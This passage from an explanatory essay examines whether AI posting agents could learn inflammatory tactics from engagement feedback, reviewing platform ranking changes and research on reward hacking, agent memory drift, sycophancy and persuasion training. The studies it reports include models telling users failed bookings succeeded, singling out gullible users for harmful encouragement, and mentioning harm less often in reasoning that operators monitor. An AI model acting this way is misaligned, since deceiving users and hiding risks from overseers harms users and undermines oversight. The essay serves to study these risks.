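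These experiments also leave out how ranking affects the people who write posts, a point Milli and colleagues make about the Meta research. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand readers, everyone who writes for the platform still faces the old incentives. If outrage brings reach and writers learn to supply more of it, even the chronological feed becomes angrier. Agents that post are writers too, so an experiment that changes only what readers see can't measure what the agents would learn.

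### A payoff that the platform can change

X adjusts its ranking often. Mick's comparison of successive releases shows that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, in four steps. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. An agent that noticed its reach falling after one of these changes might not be able to tell whether the new weights or its audience's behavior caused the drop.

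Some newer rules target tactics that an agent might learn. In November, X added labels for posts that seem designed to push people into replying. According to X's description, it will not count predicted replies when it ranks a labelled post. Post B in the invented example would then keep only its points for likes and lose to post A at any reply weight. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active, because one of the switches that control it is not in the public code. X also has an "llm slop" label that covers AI-written replies to large accounts, so an agent that sought attention by joining other people's arguments might lose reach whatever its tone.

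A platform's choice of which engagement to count can also affect what creators earn. When X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in 2023, it paid them for adverts shown among the replies to their posts, so a post that started a long argument could earn its author money. In late 2024 it switched to paying for engagement by X's paying subscribers. If the residents' group hoped to fund its campaign this way, its agent would have had a financial reason to start arguments with anyone under the first scheme, and to please or provoke subscribers under the second.

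What an agent has learned can therefore go out of date quickly. Before July 2026, X gave replies to strangers' posts and friends' posts the same weight. By August, a reply to a friend's post counted four times as much as a reply to a stranger's. An agent trained in June to provoke strangers would have kept doing so after X made it much less useful.

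## How an agent could learn that outrage pays

Even where angry posts get more reach, an agent's behaviour changes only if its results feed back into it. Developers can train the model on those results, the agent can read them as it works, or operators can copy whichever version did best. An agent may also turn to outrage without this feedback, because its model has learned from human writing that anger attracts attention.

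| Route | What goes in | What changes | How long it lasts | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes | Clicks, votes or other results for many posts | The model's weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Noisy data, penalties for drifting, training against hostility |
| Notes and metrics | The agent's past posts and their results | The text the agent reads before it acts | Until someone deletes or overrides the notes | Instructions to distrust the notes, operators who read them |
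| Selection | Results for competing agents, prompts or drafts | Which version survives | Until another version does better | No inflammatory version among the candidates |
| Knowledge from human text | A goal or persona in the prompt | Which learned habits the model draws on | As long as the prompt stays in place | Training against hostility, wrong beliefs about the audience |

### Training on outcomes

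Meta has already trained a model on the public's response, though for advertising and not for campaigning. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they taught it to write ads that more people click:

1. They collected past ads for which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture and target audience. In each pair of texts, they marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner.
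2. They trained a second model, known as a reward model, to predict which text would win.
3. The first model wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ads more likely. The researchers subtracted points for length and for drifting too far from the original model.

They then ran a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers. Those who had the new model got a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those whose model only imitated good ads, a relative gain of 6.7%. The test shows that a model can learn from clicks, but not what kind of wording attracted them.

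Comparing texts in pairs removes much of the noise in public response. When two ads share a picture and an audience, a difference in clicks probably comes from the words. A residents' group with one account has no such pairs, but a company that runs thousands of campaigns might.

Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which matter more to advertisers but are too rare to give a clear signal. Developers of campaign agents would be tempted to use shares in the same way, because shares arrive every hour, while the council may vote on the lead pipes only once.

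Meta trained its model in a single round on old data, so the model could not test new kinds of ads on the public. It would learn that outrage works only if angry texts had performed better in the old data, or if the reward model predicted that they would. El and Zou avoided this limit with a simulated audience, which can rate new drafts immediately. Advertisers using Meta's model also had to choose each text before it ran, so they could reject any they disliked.

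Earlier training against abuse should also hold a model back, but new training can weaken its effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, such as coding problems. The models became less safe even when this training material contained nothing openly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

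### Notes and metrics the agent reads back

An agent that keeps a file of its past posts can learn without retraining. The residents' agent might write in its file, "Posts that name the councillor get twice as many replies," and read that line before drafting the next post.

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that remembered its past cases and the ratings customers gave it. They tested it every ten rounds for 100 rounds. It behaved well until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It had then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings.

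In a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of the time. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had scored well in the past but harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, none of the models chose such an action. In one case, a medical agent offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. The hand-written memories contained a clear pattern, so the test shows how models respond to such a pattern, but not how often one would form by itself.

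An angry post probably gets 10–20% more shares, an advantage that is hard to detect from one account. But an agent that keeps notes on its results could conclude that anger works after a single angry post happens to do well. It could decide in the same way that puns or posting at 7 a.m. increased its shares, so notes make learning faster but less reliable.

Notes are easier to inspect and remove than a change in weights. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves cut harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. But an operator who installs a newer model may keep the notes the old one wrote. Some agents can also edit the file that sets their personality, so a conclusion drawn from one post could become a standing instruction.

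### Selection

Operators often try several versions of an agent. The residents' group could run ten sets of instructions for a month and then copy the set whose posts got the most shares. The group wouldn't need to know why those posts were shared more. If the instructions happened to produce angrier posts, every agent given them would tend to write that way. Agents may also copy one another's successful tactics without an operator's help.

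Shao and colleagues give an example of selection changing a behaviour that nobody was measuring. They used software to try different procedures for a coding agent over 20 rounds and kept the one that solved the most problems. The chosen procedure looked harmless. The agent wrote three answers, then combined them or picked the best. But its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the model stayed the same. In the final step, the agent tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful.

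A simple calculation shows how quickly selection can work. Suppose each draft a model writes is inflammatory with probability *p* and sober otherwise. The model writes two drafts of each post, and the audience picks one. If one draft is inflammatory and the other is sober, the audience picks the inflammatory one with probability *w*. The developer then retrains the model on the winning drafts. Assume that the share of inflammatory drafts the retrained model writes equals their share among the winners.

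The winner can be inflammatory in two ways:

- Both drafts are inflammatory, which happens with probability *p*².
- Only one draft is inflammatory, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the audience prefers it, which happens with probability *w*.

Adding these gives the model's new probability of writing an inflammatory post:

***p′* = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w***

If *p* starts at 1% and *w* is 0.6, one round raises *p* to about 1.2%. After ten rounds it is 6%, and an operator who reads a few dozen posts might not notice. It reaches 29% after 20 rounds, passes 50% in round 25 and exceeds 90% by round 36. If *w* is 0.5, the audience has no preference and *p* doesn't change, while any lower *w* makes *p* fall.

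A *w* of 0.6 is probably too high for most audiences. If an inflammatory post earns 20% more shares and the audience's choices follow the same ratio, *w* is about 0.55 (1.2 ÷ 2.2). With this smaller preference, *p* still passes one half, but later, in round 48.

Let *p* be the share of agents that use inflammatory tactics. If operators compare agents in random pairs and replace each loser with a copy of the winner, *p* follows the same formula on average.

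Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the mathematics for any number of drafts and many kinds of output. They proved that a model retrained only on preferred outputs ends up producing only the best-liked outputs among those it could produce at the start. If the audience chooses from a very large number of drafts each time, *t* rounds of selection give the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for drifting from the model's original behaviour. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty.

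Developers can counter this by mixing the original model's output into every round of training. In the example, if half of each training set comes from the original model, *p* settles at about 1.2% under Ferbach and colleagues' version of the formula. If only a tenth does, *p* eventually reaches about 46%. With *w* at 0.6, *p* shifts from staying low to climbing high when the original model's share falls below about a sixth.

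The audience may change as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which people's tastes gradually shift towards what the model shows them. Without outside material, whichever output has an early advantage eventually takes over, but enough outside material leads to a single stable mixture, whatever the starting point. In the pipes campaign, *w* might rise as angry posts change who follows the account.

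Real retraining is less exact than in these models. If the winning posts are shorter as well as angrier, the agent might learn only to be brief. It could also overgeneralize and become hostile in other settings.

### Why the model has to try outrage first

If *p* is zero, the formula gives zero in every later round, no matter how much the audience would have liked an inflammatory post, because training cannot reward a post the model never writes. Researchers call it exploration when a model tries outputs whose reward is still unknown.

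Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model normally gives every possible text some chance of appearing, but many texts are so unlikely that nobody will see them in practice. If a model writes an inflammatory post once in a million drafts, the chance of seeing one in 10,000 drafts is only about 1%.

A rare tactic can also disappear by chance. Suppose *p* is 0.01% and a developer compares 1,000 pairs of drafts. There is about an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 drafts is inflammatory. If none is, and retraining reproduces the winners exactly, *p* falls to zero and stays there.

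Studies of mathematics and other problems with checkable answers suggest that exploration seriously limits what models learn through reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after such training, giving them up to thousands of attempts at each question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised one model's success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per question the original model also solved everything. Across six such comparisons, at most 2% of the trained models' successes were on questions that the original had never solved. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reached the stronger conclusion that the reasoning abilities of models trained by the methods of the time stayed within the limits of the original models. Wu and colleagues did find some new successes, so the limit is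 not absolute.

Outrage is much easier to produce than a difficult proof. Models can already imitate it, and a low *p* probably reflects later training against hostility more than a lack of skill. An operator could raise *p* with a single line in the prompt, such as "be fearless and name names". The agent would then produce more outrage that the audience could reward.

Rare tactics can also emerge through scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) warns that a model can look safe in a small test and still misbehave once it handles billions of requests. If a popular agent product published ten million posts, a tactic used in one post per million would appear about ten times. If one of those posts did very well, an agent could save the tactic in its notes long before training reinforced it.

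### What a goal or persona brings out

The fourth route starts before the agent posts anything. Pre-training exposes a model to many kinds of writers, including campaigners who attack their opponents. A goal such as "get people talking" or a persona such as "a fiery local activist" can lead the model to write like those campaigners. This doesn't change the model's weights or memory, and the behavior usually ends when the operator removes the instruction.

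*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's writing. A model that can work out who is speaking can better predict what comes next, so pre-training may teach it to simulate many speakers. On this hypothesis, later training builds the polite assistant from fragments of those speakers, and it may inherit their values along with their style.

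*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers evidence that much of what a model learns in pre-training survives later training. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular traits early in a model's pre-training. When they applied these patterns to the finished model, it still showed more of the corresponding trait. Later training had weakened some traits without removing them. If hostility works the same way, an unusual persona might strengthen it again.

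Further training can also make a model pick up a style that nobody intended. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant then took on some of the characters' traits, including arbitrary habits such as mentioning crows. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on Reddit text moved their replies to toxic messages closer to the toxic style of those messages. An operator who fine-tuned an agent to sound like a real resident could accidentally give it a toxic style, even with no reward for hostility.

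### What models already assume about engagement

When an operator asks for engagement, the agent has to rely on its model's assumptions about what people respond to. These assumptions can be quite wrong.

In *Too Good to Be Real*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question, because popular questions attract more votes. For a closer comparison, they chose 900 questions and took four real answers to each, ranging from the least to the most popular. They asked four language models to write an answer for each level of popularity, from "bottom-ranked" to "highly viral".

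DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the four models, also scored every answer on logic (claims, evidence and reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (readability, framing and memorable phrases). The table shows how closely each score followed popularity on the 565 questions that called for a subjective answer, with DeepSeek-V3.2 writing the AI answers. A value of 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

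| Quality | AI answers, by popularity requested | Real answers, by actual popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| Affect | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Expression | 0.54 | 0.22 |

When DeepSeek aimed for more popular answers, it added logic, expression and affect, but logic most of all. Real popularity had almost no relationship with logic, a weak one with expression and an even weaker one with affect. Zhang and colleagues also trained software to predict popularity from the AI answers of all four models. It picked the most popular of four real answers 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

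This is poor evidence that anger in particular is rewarded. Affect includes empathy, admiration and nostalgia as well as anger, and it was only slightly linked to popularity. Votes also depend on when an answer appeared and who wrote it. When 100 students compared real answers with ordinary AI ones, they preferred the AI answer in 60% of pairs, even though it usually seemed less human. The models may have been better at writing answers that careful readers like than at predicting votes.

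Models make different assumptions when they choose among other people's posts. In *Polarization by Default*, an audit published in April 2026, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues gave three models only the text of 100 posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked each model to recommend ten. They used six prompts. Five asked for posts that were engaging, popular, informative, controversial or of general interest, and the sixth said only "Rank these posts."

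The "engaging" prompt, which mentioned likes, shares and comments, led all three models to choose posts that were more toxic and more negative than the average post available. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the chosen posts scored above that average by 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.12 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and only 0.03 for GPT-4o Mini. With the "informative" prompt, all three avoided toxic posts. A similar request to the "engaging" one, for posts that would be "most popular/viral with a general audience", produced more positive and less polarised choices than a request for engagement.

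The models also favoured posts that software rated as polarised, even when the prompt only asked them to rank posts. But on each platform, the average polarisation score almost matched the share of posts about news and social issues (for example, 0.45 and 44.6% on X), so the score may have measured a post's subject more than its writer's hostility.

The two studies suggest that a model can associate toxicity with engagement and still write a tidy, well-argued answer when asked to go viral. Their results may differ because people use question-and-answer sites differently from X. Training against hostility may also restrain what a model writes more than what it selects. If so, an agent that drafts 20 posts and picks the one it expects to do best could publish something angrier than it would have written in a single attempt.

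### Why feedback can teach what a prompt does not

A prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned about an audience, whereas real results can correct the model's mistakes. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) documents this difference at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Nextdoor emailed individual posts to its users, normally with the first few words of the post as the subject line. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write more appealing subject lines.

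Overall, ChatGPT's subject lines reduced visits to the site by 6.5% compared with the original lines. For a post about a petition, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" This got 56% of the click rate of the original line, which broke off mid-sentence: "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". Telling ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post instead of writing something new helped, but visits were still 2.8% lower than with the original lines.

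Zeng and colleagues then trained a reward model on about 50,000 pairs of subject lines, each labeled with the one that had drawn more clicks, and used it to choose between ChatGPT's line and the original. Visits rose to 1% above the original level. In one case, the reward model correctly scored "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" higher than "Good morning neighbors." The researchers checked its predictions against new clicks every day and retrained it if its accuracy fell by more than 10%, so the system could adapt to changes in taste, which a fixed prompt could not do.

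Current models probably write better subject lines than the ChatGPT of 2023, but without feedback they are still guessing which ones will work. Feedback could push an agent towards outrage or away from it. If the residents' agent expects numbered arguments to spread but the town responds to accusations, the results would push it towards accusations. An agent that starts with accusations could instead be pushed towards photographs of brown tap water, if those are what the town responds to.

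## What happens when models are trained on audience approval

Some researchers have trained language models on contests in which an audience picks the better of two messages, and others on ratings that people give privately to a chatbot's replies. Training on the contests made campaign statements slightly more populist and some social media posts less accurate, while training on private ratings mostly made models warmer and more agreeable. None of these studies measured outrage itself, so they give only indirect evidence about whether an agent would learn to use it.

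### Training on a simulated audience's votes

El and Zou tested whether a model that learns to win over an audience also learns to mislead or inflame it. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

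The procedure was the same for all three tasks:

1. The model read one of 1,024 source texts and wrote two versions of the message, reasoning in writing before each one.
2. Another model, gpt-4o-mini, played 20 audience members. Each one read both versions, wrote down some thoughts and chose which to buy, vote for or like.
3. The researchers trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred.
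4. The trained model wrote messages for 1,024 new source texts. The simulated audience compared these with the untrained model's messages, and a larger model, gpt-4o, checked both sets for harmful content.

The 20 audience members were based on fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns only from the winning version. Training reduces a number called the loss:

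L₁ = −E[log π(m⁺ | a)]

Here *a* is the source text, *m⁺* is the winning version, including the reasoning before it, and π is the probability that the model would write that version from that source. E is the average over the training examples. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the winner. For example, if a winner's probability rises from 10% to 20%, its loss falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

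This formula leaves out both the losing version and the margin of victory. A statement that wins by 11 votes to 9 affects the model the same way as one that wins all 20, so the model learns nothing from the nine people who voted against it.

The other method, text feedback, also uses what the audience members wrote:

L₂ = L₁ − λE[log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The terms *t₁* to *t₂₀* are the 20 audience members' thoughts about the two versions, *m₁* and *m₂*. The number λ, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight given to these thoughts in training. The model therefore learns to predict the audience's reactions as well as to write like the winning version.

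Text feedback could help because a vote applies to a whole message. Suppose a resident votes for a post that attacks the councillor over the lead pipes, but writes that the test results were the best part. Rejection fine-tuning would reinforce the whole post, including the attack. Text feedback could also help the model associate the test results with approval.

### What the models gained and what got worse

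In the table, a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one. The percentages in brackets are relative changes. "Disinformation" means a figure that does not appear in the source, "populism" means charged populist phrases, and "unsafe encouragement" means promoting or glamorising dangerous or illegal acts.

| Task | Model and method | Gain in win rate | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Other harm |
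|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% (+57.1%) | – |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | – |
| Sales | Llama, rejection | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% (+5.7%) | – |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) | – |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22.3%) | Populism 26.69% → 30.01% (+12.5%) |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | Populism 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) |
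| Elections | Llama, rejection | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | Populism 23.02% → 24.45% (+6.2%) |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | Populism 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% (+139.2%) | Unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.69% (+5.6%) |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | Unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) |
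| Social media | Llama, rejection | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% (−14.7%) | Unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.24% (+26.5%) |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) | Unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |

El and Zou call the overall pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning competitive success achieved by sacrificing good behaviour. But their abstract pairs some gains with harms that came from different models or methods. The version listed for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, keeps these pairings.

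The abstract's sales and election figures each combine results from different trained models, while its social media figures all come from the same model and method. For sales, the 6.3-point gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from text feedback. The version with the 6.3-point gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, or about one extra pitch in 1,024. For elections, the 4.9-point gain is Llama's, but the increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) are Qwen's. Llama's own increase was larger for disinformation (26.2%) and smaller for populism (8.5%).

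The relative changes also make rare harms look more common than they are. Qwen's 188.6% increase in disinformation was a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is still substantial and probably not due to chance. Its 57.1% increase in misrepresentation amounts to only about five extra pitches, and it gained almost no sales.

Llama's social media posts became more accurate by the same measure. Before training, Llama's rate of disinformation was nearly five times Qwen's, but after text feedback the rates were close, at 5.5% and 4.8%. Perhaps the simulated users liked a certain style of post and the two models approached it from opposite directions, but two models are too few to tell.

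El and Zou then repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education level, income and whether their home was urban or rural. The untrained models never saw either audience, so they should have scored about the same both times. But Qwen's starting rate of disinformation on social media was 1.7% the first time and 2.7% the second, while Llama's was 7.8% and then 5.9%. Differences of one or two percentage points can therefore appear without any training.

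The headline increases depend heavily on these starting points. Text feedback brought Qwen to 4.8% with each audience, which is a 189% increase from the first starting point but only a 77% increase from the second.

With the second audience, election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, and El and Zou consider these two the robust results.

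### How close this comes to outrage

Neither of the two checks on the social media posts covers anger or blame. In one example, the source article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained Qwen or Llama model wrote that it had killed 80. This error misstates the death toll but doesn't direct blame at anyone.

The populism in the election task comes closer to outrage. Before training, the model described one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as standing against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second description accuses a named group of a serious wrong, which fits the usual definition of outrage fairly well.

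Populism rose in all eight comparisons, across both models, both methods and both audiences, but the increases were small. With 1,024 statements from each model, chance would typically move the difference by about 2 percentage points, and some of the increases were smaller than that. Under the selection formula given earlier, one round would produce about the increase seen in Qwen if the audience chose the populist version 58% of the time. El and Zou trained for only one round, so their results do not show whether populism would keep rising with more rounds.

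However, the populism check also counts phrases that contain no accusation. One candidate's biography includes a promise to "fight mandates and regulation that are crushing small businesses", so a model could score higher just by choosing the most combative lines from its source. People who checked 20 of gpt-4o's populism verdicts agreed with 18, but they were also looking for populist language rather than accusations.

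The election task also contained no real opponents. The simulated voters judged the statements as if they came from two candidates, but during training both statements described the same person. A model could blame "the left" in general but could not learn to attack a rival whose statement appeared beside its own. The second audience's profiles also did not mention a political party, although hostility toward the other party seems to be the strongest driver of sharing among partisans.

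El and Zou also did not control for the effects of training itself. They compared each trained model with the untrained original, but not with a copy trained on randomly chosen drafts, which would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences. This control matters because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the material is harmless. Qwen's misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in sales, which suggests that something other than success with the audience may have caused the increase.

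*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares each of 12 leading models working alone and among competitors, without training it to compete. Readers can therefore attribute any difference more confidently to competition than to fine-tuning.

### Whether real people would vote the same way

To test one of their results on people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products. In each pair, the untrained Llama wrote one description and the version trained with text feedback wrote the other. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it about 55.9% of the time.

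This is good evidence that the simulation at least partly reflected how real people respond to sales pitches. But participants only had to say which description made them more likely to buy, so a false claim could help if they didn't notice it. Nobody ran a similar test of the campaign statements or social media posts. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish a made-up claim that a simulated user would accept.

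Language models can also be poor substitutes for particular people. In *Rushes* (2026), volunteers from Microsoft's Xbox testing programme made choices as they moved through interactive stories. A simple model that used each person's past choices predicted the next one better than leading language models did. An average audience may be easier to simulate than individuals, but outrage often depends on who is reading.

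The choice of simulator could also affect the result. El and Zou used GPT-4o Mini to play the audience. In the audit by Pagan and colleagues, that model leaned much less toward toxic posts than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when choosing what to recommend. The same training might have rewarded more hostility if Claude had played the audience, although recommending posts is a different task from liking them while playing a fictional character.

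Some of these changes may occur without training. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose which memes to use in a simulated economy. When the prompt put their economic survival at risk, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. According to the study, the models already expected edgy content to be profitable, and pressure made them more likely to choose it. Under pressure, the most advanced models also mentioned the harm far less often in their reasoning, so an operator who monitored that reasoning would get fewer warnings.

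*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that fabricated claims rose more than fourfold when small models were rewarded for shifting a simulated listener's belief.

### When the approval is private

The person talking to a chatbot normally rates its replies in private. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) explored what a model could learn from such ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues retrained a small Llama model, which already had safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

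The researchers set up conversations in which a harmful reply would earn a better rating. Some users wanted encouragement for drug use or violence, and others asked for a ticket when the booking tool was broken. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful behaviour and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. When users asked political questions, it inferred their views and agreed strongly, however extreme those views were.

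In another test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on it, and behaved normally with almost everyone else. The retrained models often scored no worse than before on toxicity tests, so an evaluator who looked only for insults could miss a model that politely encourages an angry person to do something dangerous.

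Williams and colleagues built these incentives into the simulation, so their results do not show how often real users reward harmful replies. Meta has since tested a milder signal on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the "Love" reactions that users gave the Meta AI chatbot's replies.

Users gave a heart to only about one reply in 1,000. The researchers used a million past replies to train a reward model that predicted which ones would get a heart. They then combined this prediction with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

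| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase meant about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The tone became more "positive and bubbly", and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell further the more strongly a version was trained to earn hearts, by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the strongest.

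The increase in goodbyes came from a misleading correlation. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so past replies containing "bye" had received about twice as many hearts as average. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and the strongest version sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still typing.

Hearts also exclude much of the angry engagement that affects public feeds. Someone who objects to a chatbot's response is unlikely to give it a heart, whereas someone who objects to a post on a platform like X might reply to it and raise its ranking. But users seldom gave hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, so the reward model gave some proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counter this.

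### The GPT-4o episode

A much more visible example came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering or agreeing with them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

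Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, so their ratings did not reveal its sycophancy to OpenAI. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. A company that uses approval both to train a model and to check the result may fail to notice what has gone wrong.

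Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, welcomed the disclosure but considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the ratings may have caused only part of the change in the model's behavior.

OpenAI said the model tried to please people not only with compliments but also by validating their doubts, "fueling anger" and urging impulsive actions. For example, a user who is furious with a neighbour may give a thumbs-up to a response that agrees the neighbour is a monster.

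### Training on clicks

A click is usually private too, but it shows interest more than approval. In *Clickbait?*, an early attempt to use public interest as a reward, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write sensational headlines. They taught a scorer to distinguish real headlines with many comments from headlines written by a summarisation program, then used its score as the reward. Human judges found 60.8% of the model's headlines sensational.

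However, the scorer compared popular human headlines with machine-written ones, not with unpopular human ones, so it may have partly learned what human writing looked like. The researchers also found that optimizing too hard for the score produced unnatural phrases, so they had to balance the score against imitating ordinary headlines.

Meta's advertising model, which raised click rates by 6.7%, had a more direct measure of popularity. Jiang and colleagues trained its reward model on about 7 million pairs of ads, but the reward model picked the ad with more clicks only about 57% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. A weak prediction can still be useful when a model uses it to adjust thousands of ads.

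Too much training on this prediction made the ads repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore checked the model's output with a second reward model and a small group of human raters, and chose a version from before the quality fell too far. Advertisers given this version created 18.5% more variations of their ads, so they seem to have liked its writing.

The published results do not show whether the ads became more emotional, more aggressive or less honest. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views and the number of ads, and mention tone only as something future models should be able to control. Few advertisers would have approved an ad that insulted their customers.

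Research on headlines suggests that anger might not have helped much anyway. PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests* describes a large study of headlines from Upworthy, a site known for clickbait, in which anger had no effect on clicks but sadness increased them. Upworthy has an unusual style, so the result may not apply to other publishers.

### Why public contests may teach attack

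Robertson suggests that people may click and share for different reasons, because clicking is private and sharing is public. A resident might read a sad story about a child with lead poisoning without telling anyone, but sharing an angry post about the councillor shows friends which side the resident is on. Someone who gives a thumbs-up in a private chat isn't showing friends which side they are on.

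How approval is counted may also matter. Suppose 12 of 20 residents blame the councillor for the lead pipes and the other 8 support her. If all 20 vote on the same two posts, an attack on her could win 12 to 8, and rejection fine-tuning would then train the agent on the attack. If the agent wrote to each resident privately, it could criticise her to the 12 and praise her to the 8, and perhaps win approval from all 20.

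In the private case, attacking the councillor is rewarded only when the reader already dislikes her, and insulting the reader is almost never rewarded, so the agent would learn to tell people what they want to hear. In the public case, the agent has to choose one message for everyone. It can still be rewarded if that message offends a minority, and the councillor has at most one vote against it.

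This account fits the warmer chatbots and the more populist campaign statements, but El and Zou's experiment tests only part of it. The experiment included a majority vote, but its simulated voters read the statements separately and had no social rewards, such as impressing friends, for taking sides in public. Those rewards might make attacks more successful.

A message can also flatter its readers while attacking someone else, as when a post tells residents that they are decent people betrayed by a corrupt council. If the agent's followers already agree with one another, approval from the group may reward much the same messages as approval from each person in private.

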